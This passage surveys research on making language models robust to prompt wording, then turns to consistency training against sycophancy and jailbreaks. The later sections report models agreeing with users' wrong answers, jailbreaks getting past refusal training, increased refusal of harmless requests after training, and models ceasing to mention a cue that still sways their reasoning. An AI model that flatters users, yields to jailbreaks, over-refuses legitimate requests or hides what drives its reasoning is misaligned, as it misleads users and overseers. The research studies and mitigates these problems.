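Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. They measured the average F1 score and agreement, which is the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. The table gives changes in percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B relative to the same model before training.

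| Training | Agreement | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling all templates toward one another | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote only | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Majority vote and alignment (Flip-Flop Consistency) | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

All three methods used the same training templates. The vote accounts for nearly all of the gain, while alignment raised F1 by half a point and did not improve agreement. With Llama 3.2 3B, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

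The comparison with the untrained model favors the trained models in one respect, because they were trained on unlabeled items from the same task. But the method also worked across tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations. They also held out some templates during training, and for one dataset, training on five templates improved results on the other five. Training on more templates usually helped further, although F1 fell slightly on one dataset when they trained on ten. The held-out templates came from the same public collection as the training ones, and the tests didn't include typos or deliberately misleading changes.

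A method that rewards agreement could also teach a model to treat every item alike. To check for this, Hejabi and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors before and after training. The vectors had not collapsed together on four datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Items with the same correct label moved closer together, while the distance between labels stayed the same or grew.

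The failures occurred where the vote was unreliable. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the original model had an F1 of only 11.5, although its answers under two templates agreed 85% of the time. Training raised agreement to 87% but lowered F1 to 10.0. This is a spurious invariance, since the model became more consistent but its answers were often wrong.

The same risk arises with open-ended answers, which may have no single correct label. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train systems that look up documents before answering. Answers to paraphrased questions earn a higher reward the more they resemble one another. For short factual questions, the reward also depends on accuracy, but for long answers it depends only on similarity. The study's comparison methods include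 ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, which provides similar variety in wording. Paraphrases often led the system to retrieve different documents, so some of the inconsistency arose before the language model started to write.

### Aligning internal vectors

In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply a SimCLR-style contrastive loss to instructions. In their method, CoIN, each training example consists of an instruction, an input and the correct answer. Its matching example has a reworded instruction but the same input and answer. Non-matching examples have the original instruction but a different input and answer. For the instruction "Is this sentence grammatical?", a non-matching example would contain another sentence with the opposite answer. Yan and colleagues first used examples from other tasks as non-matches, but this helped little because the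 model could already tell them apart from the original example.

The contrastive loss compares the model's vectors at the last token of each example, after the answer. Ordinary cross-entropy preserves the model's ability to generate text. No non-matching example has the same input with a different task, so a vector that kept the sentence and the answer but dropped the instruction would satisfy the contrastive loss. Only the cross-entropy loss trains the model to use the instruction. Tian and colleagues found a similar problem in vision, where a network matched images by their background and lost the digit.

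The experiment used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model based on LLaMA, and 52,000 examples from 25 datasets. The baseline was trained on the same data, and therefore the same wordings, but with cross-entropy only. Both models then received unfamiliar instructions, changed in several ways, for ten language understanding datasets.

| Test instructions | Cross-entropy only | CoIN |
|---|---|---|
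| Unchanged | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Typos | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Substituted words | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random letters and digits at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrases | 67.9% | 69.4% |

CoIN trained only on rewordings, but its gains were larger on typos and random strings, which were new kinds of change, than on paraphrases. This is evidence against the prediction from vision that robustness grows mostly for changes similar to those in training. The gains may have been larger partly because the baseline lost more accuracy on typos and random strings, which left more room for improvement. The tasks themselves had appeared in training, and gains ranged from 1.4 points on sentiment analysis to 6.3 on judging grammar. Yan and colleagues also chose the weight of the contrastive loss by comparing scores on these kinds of altered instructions. Choosing settings this way can inflate the result, as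 it did for IRM on Colored MNIST.

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) studied models that act instead of answering questions. In one text-based environment, the model had to complete household tasks by choosing from a list of actions. The prompt described the goal, the surroundings, the objects the model carried and the possible actions. Four formats presented this information in different orders, with or without tags, or as ordinary prose.

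Models that learned the tasks in one format could lose more than 30 points of success in another, possibly because their internal vectors depended more on the format than on the situation. In a 78-million-parameter model, two different situations in the same format had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of 0.38. Reinforcement learning in all four formats made success more even across formats but barely changed these similarities.

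Their remedy compares three vectors. Let $z_i(s)$ represent situation $s$ in format $i$, and let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between two vectors. For another situation $s'$, the loss is

$$\max\big(\Delta(z_i(s), z_j(s)) - \Delta(z_i(s), z_i(s')) + 1,\; 0\big).$$

The loss is zero when a situation's representation in one format is closer, by at least 1, to its representation in another format than to a different situation's representation in the first format. The model was trained on the tasks in only one format, but the loss covered all four. The evaluation then compared its success in a fifth format with that of a model trained on the tasks in all four.

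| Model | Practice in four formats | Practice in one format, contrastive loss on four |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The baseline was trained on the same four formats, so the gains don't come from greater variety. But its training was divided among them, and Aissi and colleagues found that it never reached the peak success of a model trained on one. Training a model on all four formats with the contrastive loss would have given a cleaner comparison. The fifth format was unfamiliar, but its new section names, new order and extra tag changed much the same things as the other four.

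The contrastive loss also raised the similarity between the vectors for the same situation in two formats from 0.38 to 0.81 in the smallest model. Different situations in the same format still had a similarity of 0.91, so the format still strongly influenced the vectors. Results were more mixed in the second environment, where the model had to explore a grid. The 780-million-parameter model did slightly worse with the contrastive loss than with practice in four formats, and the largest model did badly with prose prompts. Still, these experiments show that a model can transfer a skill learned in one format to others without practicing it there. Aissi and colleagues also support this conclusion with evidence of better answers to questions about the household environment.

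### Searching for difficult variations

Average accuracy can improve while the model still does badly on the worst wording. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, therefore focus on improving the worst case. They found that the paraphrase that gets the worst answer tends to lie farther from the original request in the model's internal space. The correlation between this distance and the loss in quality was 0.36, so distance is a weak guide to which wording will fail.

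Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, doesn't write any paraphrases. It adds a shift $\delta$ to the model's vectors at one layer and treats the result as if it came from a reworded prompt. Training alternates between two loops. With the model fixed, the inner loop looks for the largest shift that barely changes the loss on the desired answer:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon,$$

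where $J_0$ is the loss without the shift and $J_\delta$ the loss with it. A penalty enforces the limit, and its weight grows whenever the shift raises the loss by more than $\epsilon$. The outer loop then holds the shift fixed and updates the model to lower $J_\delta$. Some training steps use ordinary examples without a shift.

The closest counterpart in vision is adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful small change to an image. The search here is milder because the desired answer must stay about as likely as before, a constraint meant to preserve meaning. This constraint excludes shifts that would imitate a bad paraphrase, since a bad paraphrase makes the desired answer much less likely. The inner loop instead finds distant changes that the model already handles almost as well as the original.

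Fu and Barez tested the method on everyday requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. A language model judged each answer against GPT-4's answer to the original request. To get the worst-case win rate, they took the lowest score among each request's wordings and averaged these scores over all requests.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
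| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning with added paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Consistency loss on paraphrases | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| Latent adversarial training with a size limit | 2.04% | 1.38% | 2.50% |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning range from about 0.5 to 4 points. The comparison is fair because neither of these two methods was trained on paraphrases, so human-readable paraphrases were a new kind of variation for both. But a simpler method did better in the worst case on two of the three models. The average win rate rose by only 0.1 to 1.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and for Llama 3 8B the win rate on the original requests fell from 15.1% to 12.6%.

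The worst-case results also look unstable. In separate experiments, Fu and Barez report 4.98% for the same method on Llama 3 8B. This differs from the figure in the table by much more than the gain the table shows for that model. The benchmark has only 100 requests, and the 13-billion-parameter model, which has the largest gain in the table, answered just 40 of them, the fewest of any model.

### Larger gains than vision predicts

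The controlled tests in vision suggested that an invariance loss would change average accuracy by about a point or less. CoIN and the contrastive loss for agents produced larger gains over baselines trained on the same prompts. One reason may be that both compare versions of the same item, which none of the original DomainBed methods did.

Tuning may be another reason. An added loss has a weight to adjust, unlike plain training on varied prompts, and each value a researcher tries is another chance of a good score. When Sadrieh and Štefánik gave PPCL, CoIN and plain training the same search over learning rates, the added losses mostly failed to beat the best arrangement of plain multi-template data. Model size may also matter, since the largest model fine-tuned with any of these methods had 13 billion parameters, and bigger models may have less to gain.

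## A controlled comparison of prompt-robustness training

The gains in the previous section come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they don't show which method works best. In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik ran the same test on PPCL (with its consistency loss), CoIN (with its contrastive loss) and plain training on several templates, much as DomainBed had done in vision.

### Four models and several ways of training

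Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four base models with no prior instruction tuning: Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. They updated all the weights of the two smaller models and used LoRA for the two larger ones. The 48 training datasets cover question answering, summarization, sentiment, topics and paraphrases. The 11 test datasets cover other tasks, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another or which of two causes is more plausible. Each dataset has 4 to 15 human-written templates.

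They compared four ways of arranging the training data in batches, the groups of examples behind each update of the weights:

- one template per dataset, as in standard fine-tuning;
- all templates, with the prompts shuffled at random;
- all templates, with every version of an item in the same batch;
- all templates, but only one per batch, as in PAFT.

PPCL and CoIN require all versions of an item to have the same expected answer, so they used only the largest group of templates whose expected answers agree. An extra run with shuffled prompts from the same group is a fairer baseline for them.

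The main score, Rouge-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the model's reply shares, in order, with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "the parking meter expired" and the model writes "because the parking meter expired", four of the reply's five words match and the score is 0.89. The table gives the average score over all templates, then the score on the worst template.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
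|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 |
| Shuffled | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 |
| Shuffled, shared answers only | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.634 / 0.473 | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.663 / 0.477 |
| All versions in one batch | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 |
| One template per batch | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 |
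| PPCL | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 |
| CoIN | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 |

The small models gained the most from training on several templates. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. Training on more templates also takes more steps, so Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on a single template for five passes over the data to roughly match the number of steps. This raised the worst-template scores only to 0.242 and 0.354. Extra training therefore explains about a fifth of the gain on the Llama model and a third on the Qwen model.

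Llama3.1-8B is an exception. Its worst-template score fell from 0.519 to between 0.458 and 0.493 with every method except CoIN, and several of these declines were statistically significant. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the model was already strong after single-template training and made most of its improvement in the first 1,000 steps.

The decline may not be a stable result, however. Sadrieh ran almost the same experiment for his thesis, where every method trained on several templates scored at least slightly higher on this model's worst template than training on only each dataset's first template. Other worst-template scores also differ. CoIN's on Llama3.2-1B is 0.302 in the paper and 0.384 in the thesis, and PPCL's on Llama3.1-8B is 0.470 in the paper and 0.563 in the thesis. The thesis used slightly different test templates, which may explain part of this. The significance tests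 resample the test items, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Differences of a few points in worst-template scores are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### The remaining gap

Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of the average score, and it was largest after training on a single template. With several templates, the gap was about 40% when all versions of an item shared a batch, 42% with one template per batch, 43% for CoIN and 47% for PPCL.

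Much of the gap seems to come from templates that require differently worded answers, such as "yes" or "no" in one and "true" or "false" in another. When Sadrieh scored the models on only those test templates that share an expected answer, the gap for shuffled training across the four models was about 18%, compared with 44% on all the test templates. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because a smaller set of templates has less extreme best and worst members. Even so, the 44% gap includes failures to give the answer in the requested form as well as sensitivity to rewording.

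For most of these models, putting solved examples in the prompt worked less well than training. With four examples from the test dataset, the untrained Llama3.2-1B averaged 0.192. Qwen3-8B did much better this way, averaging 0.660 and scoring 0.469 on its worst template, but its best trained versions reached 0.673 and 0.485.

### What the added losses contributed

Comparing PPCL and CoIN with shuffled training on the same templates shows what each method adds. Averaged over the four models, the average score was 0.4 points lower (out of 100) with PPCL and 0.5 lower with CoIN. The vision results had suggested a change of about a point or less. PPCL lowered the worst-template score by 1.1 points, while CoIN raised it by 0.7.

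Results varied more between models than these averages show. PPCL lost 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B but gained 1.5 on Llama3.1-8B. CoIN had the highest average of all methods on Qwen3-8B, though it was only half a point ahead of shuffled training on all templates.

Sadrieh's thesis isolates the effect of PPCL's consistency term more closely, because it includes runs with the same templates and batch arrangement but without the term. Adding the term raised the average score by 1.7 points on Llama3.2-1B, 1.5 on Llama3.1-8B and 0.8 on Qwen3-8B, and lowered it by 3.6 on Qwen3-0.6B. So the term may well have helped in some cases, but shuffling the data usually helped as much or more. The comparison isn't exact, because PPCL had a different learning rate on three of the models.

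PPCL also did best on Llama3.1-8B when Sadrieh and Štefánik scored the models by rank accuracy, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers instead of grading the written replies. PPCL reached 58.7% on average and 48.7% on the worst template, while shuffled training reached 56.4% and 45.6%. On Qwen3-8B, the methods differed by at most 0.3 points. All of these scores were close to 50%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, although Sadrieh attributes the small differences to a ceiling.

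Further tuning could change the comparison. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rates but kept CoIN's temperature and loss weight from the original work. They did tune the weight of PPCL's consistency term on the two small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave similar results, while a weight of 100 cut the average score from 0.509 to 0.353. Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested only one method for each kind of loss, and most of the tasks call for short answers from a fixed set. PPCL and CoIN might perform differently on long replies or in models with more than 8 billion parameters.

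### Why CoIN's separation didn't help

An added loss can fail because training doesn't improve the quantity the loss targets, or because improving that quantity doesn't make the model more robust. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore measured the quantity each loss targets.

For CoIN, they compared the model's internal vectors for the same item in two templates with its vectors for different items. Let $h_{j,l}$ be the vector for item $j$ in template $l$. The contrastive difference is

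$$\operatorname{avg}_{l\neq l'}\Big[\cos(h_{j,l},h_{j,l'})-\operatorname{avg}_{j'\neq j}\cos(h_{j,l},h_{j',l'})\Big].$$

If the two versions of the parking-ticket question have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.3 to other questions, the difference is 0.6. A difference near zero means that the vectors for two versions of a question are hardly more alike than those for two different questions.

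They took these vectors at two points in the text. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN across the four models, and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN's lead over the other methods was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models. On both Llama models, CoIN separated the items less well than the best plain method. For Llama3.2-1B, the difference was 0.21 with CoIN and 0.26 with one template per batch.

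A deployed model has to start its answer at the end of the prompt. By the end of the answer, the text already contains the correct answer. CoIN's non-matching examples always have a different answer, so a vector taken at that point could satisfy the loss by recording little besides the answer, which would not help the model find it.

CoIN's separation carried over to unseen tasks. On Llama3.2-1B, the difference at the end of the answer was 0.78 on those tasks and 0.79 on new items from the training tasks. The separation did not carry over from the end of the answer to the end of the prompt.

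To try to fix this, Sadrieh applied the loss at the end of the prompt on the two small models. The difference there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. But the average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on the first model and 4.4 on the second, and individual answers varied as much as before or slightly more. Across the training methods, a larger difference at the end of the prompt had been correlated with higher scores. The experiment suggests that this correlation isn't causal, since increasing the difference directly did not improve the models.

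### Consistency on familiar and unseen tasks

For PPCL, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities under different templates. They measured it on new items from the training tasks, using the training templates, and on the unseen test tasks. The table gives the divergence for the first token of the answer, and lower values mean more similar outputs.

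| Model | Tasks | One template per dataset | Shuffled | PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | Familiar | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| | Unseen | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Familiar | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| | Unseen | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Familiar | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| | Unseen | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B | Familiar | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| | Unseen | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

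On familiar tasks, PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on both Llama models. On unseen tasks, it had the highest divergence on Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. On Llama3.1-8B, it came second to training with all versions in one batch, which has no consistency term.

Plain training on several templates showed much the same pattern. Compared with training on one template, shuffled training reduced the divergence by 60 to 78% on familiar tasks, but its effect on unseen tasks ranged from a 22% reduction to a 19% increase. Most of the consistency that models learned from several templates was therefore tied to the tasks or templates they had trained on. The experiment can't separate the two, because the unseen tasks came with their own templates.

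Sadrieh found a similar contrast when he varied the number of training templates. On Llama3.2-1B, going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.3 raised the worst-template score from 0.472 to 0.662 on familiar tasks, but only from 0.274 to 0.309 on unseen ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gains were 16 points on familiar tasks and 6 on unseen ones. Each added template tended to help less than the one before. On familiar tasks, adding a second template raised Llama3.2-1B's average score by 8 points, and adding a third raised it by less than 2.

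This helps explain why PPCL and CoIN did so well in their original tests, where the tasks were familiar. Those tests may be more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model for one known purpose. A general-purpose assistant receives requests for tasks that were not in its training data, so its situation is closer to the test by Sadrieh and Štefánik.

### When templates pull the weights in different directions

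Sadrieh and Štefánik also studied how templates interact during training by computing a separate gradient for each template and comparing the gradients. Each gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error under that template.

Imagine a model with only two weights. Under template A, the best small change is to raise the first weight by 2 units and the second by 1. Under template B, it is to raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1. Averaging the two gives

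$$\tfrac12\big[(2,1)+(2,-1)\big]=(2,0).$$

The two templates produce the same change to the first weight but opposite changes to the second, so the sign conflict is 50%. The opposite changes cancel when averaged, which leaves the second weight unchanged. The cosine similarity of the two templates' changes is 0.6, so they still point in broadly the same direction. Each has a length of about 2.24 and their average has a length of 2, so averaging loses about 11% of the length.

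In the two Llama models, gradients from different templates had conflicting signs on 57% and 64% of the parameters. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.54, and averaging them shortened the gradient by 18 to 20%. The conflict was strongest in the early layers. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of parameters in conflict fell by about 23 percentage points from the first layer to the last, perhaps because later layers depend less on the exact wording.

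The figure of 57 to 64% can make the conflict seem larger than it is, because a parameter counts as soon as any two templates have gradients of opposite sign, however small. If the signs were random and independent, five templates would conflict on 94% of the parameters. The measured gradients agree far more than random signs would, as the positive cosine similarity also shows.

Sadrieh and Štefánik use the conflict to explain why one template per batch works better than putting all versions of an item together. But applying A's change and then B's moves the weights by (4, 0), the same as two averaged steps would. Separate batches therefore don't remove the conflict, at least when the steps are small enough that the first barely affects the second gradient. Grouping all versions together also puts fewer different items in each batch, which could explain a difference even without any conflict.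 The difference was also small on the two small models, where grouping lowered the best-template score by two to three points but slightly raised the worst-template score.

Sadrieh tested the role of conflict more directly by changing how the gradients are combined. His method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of each template's gradient. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three templates give a weight gradients of +1, +1 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1/3, while Prompt-TIES gives +1.

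On the two small models, this roughly halved how much an item's score varied between templates, compared with ordinary averaging of the same batches. The variance fell from 0.119 to 0.067 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 on Qwen3-0.6B, excluding items that the model couldn't solve under any template. The average score fell by less than a point, and the worst-template score rose by one or two points at most. The model answered four of six difficult COPA items the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

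This is some evidence that gradient conflict contributes to unstable answers, but the effect depends on the model and on how answers are scored. It was much smaller on Llama3.1-8B and absent on Qwen3-8B, possibly because changes to LoRA's added weights are harder to combine one weight at a time. With rank accuracy, the variance fell by only about 11% on Llama3.2-1B and 2% on Qwen3-0.6B. So the method may mainly stabilize the form of the written answers, and have less effect on the model's preference for the correct option.

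### Smaller changes to the prompt

Two earlier comparisons tested smaller prompt changes than new templates. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) varied capitalization, spacing, separators and answer-option labels. It tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The baseline was a model without additional training, given two solved examples in the prompt. The paper measured sensitivity by the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

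Fine-tuning with varied formats raised accuracy considerably, but it significantly reduced the spread on only one of the eight models, increased it on another and made no clear difference on the other six. Adding PPCL's consistency term lowered accuracy and increased the spread on every model for which Seleznyov and colleagues report results. They didn't fine-tune a model on a single format, so their study can't show how much the variety of formats contributed. It can show the effect of the consistency term, because they fine-tuned models both with and without it.

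A simpler method, batch calibration, worked better against format changes. It estimates how strongly a model favors each answer across a group of questions and subtracts this preference from the model's scores. It reduced the spread on six of the eight models and needed no training, but it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly distributed. When 90% of the questions in each task had the same correct answer, batch calibration lost more of its performance than any other method.

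In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the misspellings and word replacements that most damaged an instruction. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. Word replacements reduced accuracy by an average of 17.4% relative to the original instruction, and misspellings by 7.7%.

One of the methods, pairwise invariance, trains the model to give the damaged instruction nearly the same internal vector as the original. It reduced the drop in accuracy by about a third.

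| Method | Loss from replaced words | Loss from misspellings | Average reduction of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.4% | 7.7% | |
| Aligning internal vectors | 11.3% | 5.3% | 33.8% |
| Asking the model to repair the instruction | 13.0% | 1.6% | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuning the model to repair it, in repeated passes | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% |

The two fine-tuned methods used the same pairs of damaged and original instructions, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. Learning to rewrite the instruction helped more than learning to ignore the damage, although rewriting requires extra calls to the model. Alignment beat the untrained repair method on replaced words, which changed the instruction's meaning more. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on damaged instructions, so their results don't show what alignment adds to it.

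In all three studies, a simpler method usually matched or beat a loss that aligns outputs or internal vectors. Such a loss clearly helped Agrawal and colleagues' models compared with no protection. The other two studies compared it with plain training on varied prompts, and it made results worse in Seleznyov and colleagues' experiments and had mixed effects in Sadrieh and Štefánik's. Robustness training also transferred poorly in those two studies. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned on varied formats of an outside dataset, accuracy on their 52 tasks fell below that of models given two examples and no fine-tuning.

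None of the three studies fine-tuned a model with more than 9 billion parameters. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread of 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, which are both much larger. On single tasks, the spread for the two larger models sometimes still reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spreads to 2.8 and 1.8 points without any training, but it required running each question several times.

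## Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks, and its side effects

Unlike paraphrases, some prompts leave the wording of a request unchanged but add text that pulls the model toward a bad answer. If a user writes "I think it's A" before a multiple-choice question, many models choose A more often, even when A is wrong. This tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right is called sycophancy. *Position* notes that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because users found it too sycophantic.

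A jailbreak is a prompt that surrounds a harmful request with text meant to get past the model's training to refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance, because the model's behavior changes in response to added text that should not affect it.

Researchers have tried consistency training against both sycophancy and jailbreaks. They pair a clean prompt with a version containing added text that can trigger one of these failures. The model usually responds well to the clean prompt, so training teaches it to respond to the altered prompt in the same way. Two paraphrases offer no similar reason to use the response to one as the target for the other.

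### Learning from the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, called BCT. The model first answers a question without any misleading cue, usually reasoning step by step. The researchers then add a cue that points to one of the answer options, chosen at random. Finally, they fine-tune the model to give its original response $y$ to the altered prompt, with the loss

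$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cue}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The method needs no correct answers. As in UDA, one version of the input supplies the target for the other.

Choosing the option at random matters because the model could learn to reject whatever a user suggests if the cue always pointed to a wrong answer.

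Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user, in 64 wordings. They tested it on new datasets with nine kinds of cue. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of the options, they measured how often the answer changed. They also trained a control model on a similar amount of its own responses to clean prompts.

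| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Mislabeled example in the prompt | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside the answer | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

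The effect of the new cues fell by 37% on average, and the control achieved about a third of that reduction. This transfer is broader than the vision results would suggest, since a black square has little in common with a user's opinion. Variety in the training cues helped, as the effect fell by 20% when training used only one wording of the suggestion.

But the training didn't make the model less sensitive to the order of the options, perhaps because that cue adds no text for the model to ignore. It didn't help with paraphrases either. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrases and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is 0 when all ten agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after either BCT or the control training. The model seems to have learned to ignore added hints, which is much narrower than ignoring everything irrelevant in a prompt.

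Accuracy on clean prompts changed little, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control model scored 61.1%. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The vision results on wrong invariances would predict this kind of damage, because the text that the model has learned to discount is part of these tasks.

### Matching internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, developed a second method, activation consistency training, or ACT. In a transformer, each token has a vector that every layer reads and updates, known as the residual stream. ACT trains the model so that these vectors are nearly the same for both prompts:

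$$\operatorname{avg}_{t,l}\;\big\| h_{t,l}(x_{\text{cue}};\theta) - h_{t,l}(x_{\text{clean}};\theta_0)\big\|^2.$$

The average is over the layers $l$ and the tokens $t$ in the ending that the two prompts share. If one prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the other adds "I like answer A" before it, the shared ending is the question. The question's vectors still differ between the prompts because each can carry information from earlier tokens.

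Before any training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean vectors into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65%. ACT raised it to 64%, less than half the gain from copying at multiple layers, but that copying also covered more of the prompt.

The paper compares the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Each cell of the table gives the results before training, with ACT and with BCT, in that order. The last column averages the results on two sets of requests that look harmful but aren't.

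| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer (%) | Jailbreaks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 82.5 / 81.6 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 83.9 / 85.4 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 93.8 / 94.8 / 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 95.1 / 97.1 / 91.2 |
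| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 93.8 / 88.3 / 75.5 |

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. Neither reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 2.5 points, and accuracy rose slightly on several models.

Against jailbreaks, BCT worked much better, but it also made every model refuse harmless requests more often. Gemini changed the most, from answering 94% of them to 76%. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because there were only 191 requests.

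The training data may explain the extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly and answered when jailbroken, so every target response was a refusal. A model could lower its loss by refusing any request with an unusual framing. They expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers would solve this, but they didn't test it. Some milder BCT settings caused fewer refusals but gave weaker protection.

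The source of the target responses also matters. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini against sycophancy on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Accuracy was 89.1% after BCT, which uses the model's own responses. In the jailbreak experiments, responses from a more recent predecessor sometimes worked as well as the model's own.

During BCT, Gemma 3 4B learned to answer the clean and altered prompts in the same way, even though its internal vectors for the two prompts moved further apart. In Sadrieh's experiment with CoIN, forcing the vectors into the intended arrangement did not improve the answers. Making outputs invariant across a pair of prompts is evidently a separate goal from making representations invariant in these models.

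### Cues that the model stops mentioning

BCT trains the model on the whole response to a clean prompt, including the reasoning. That response never mentions the cue, so training on it discourages the model from mentioning the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether this hides the cue's influence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to ignore one kind of cue, a misleading argument. On questions where a cue had changed the answer to the one it suggested, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT.

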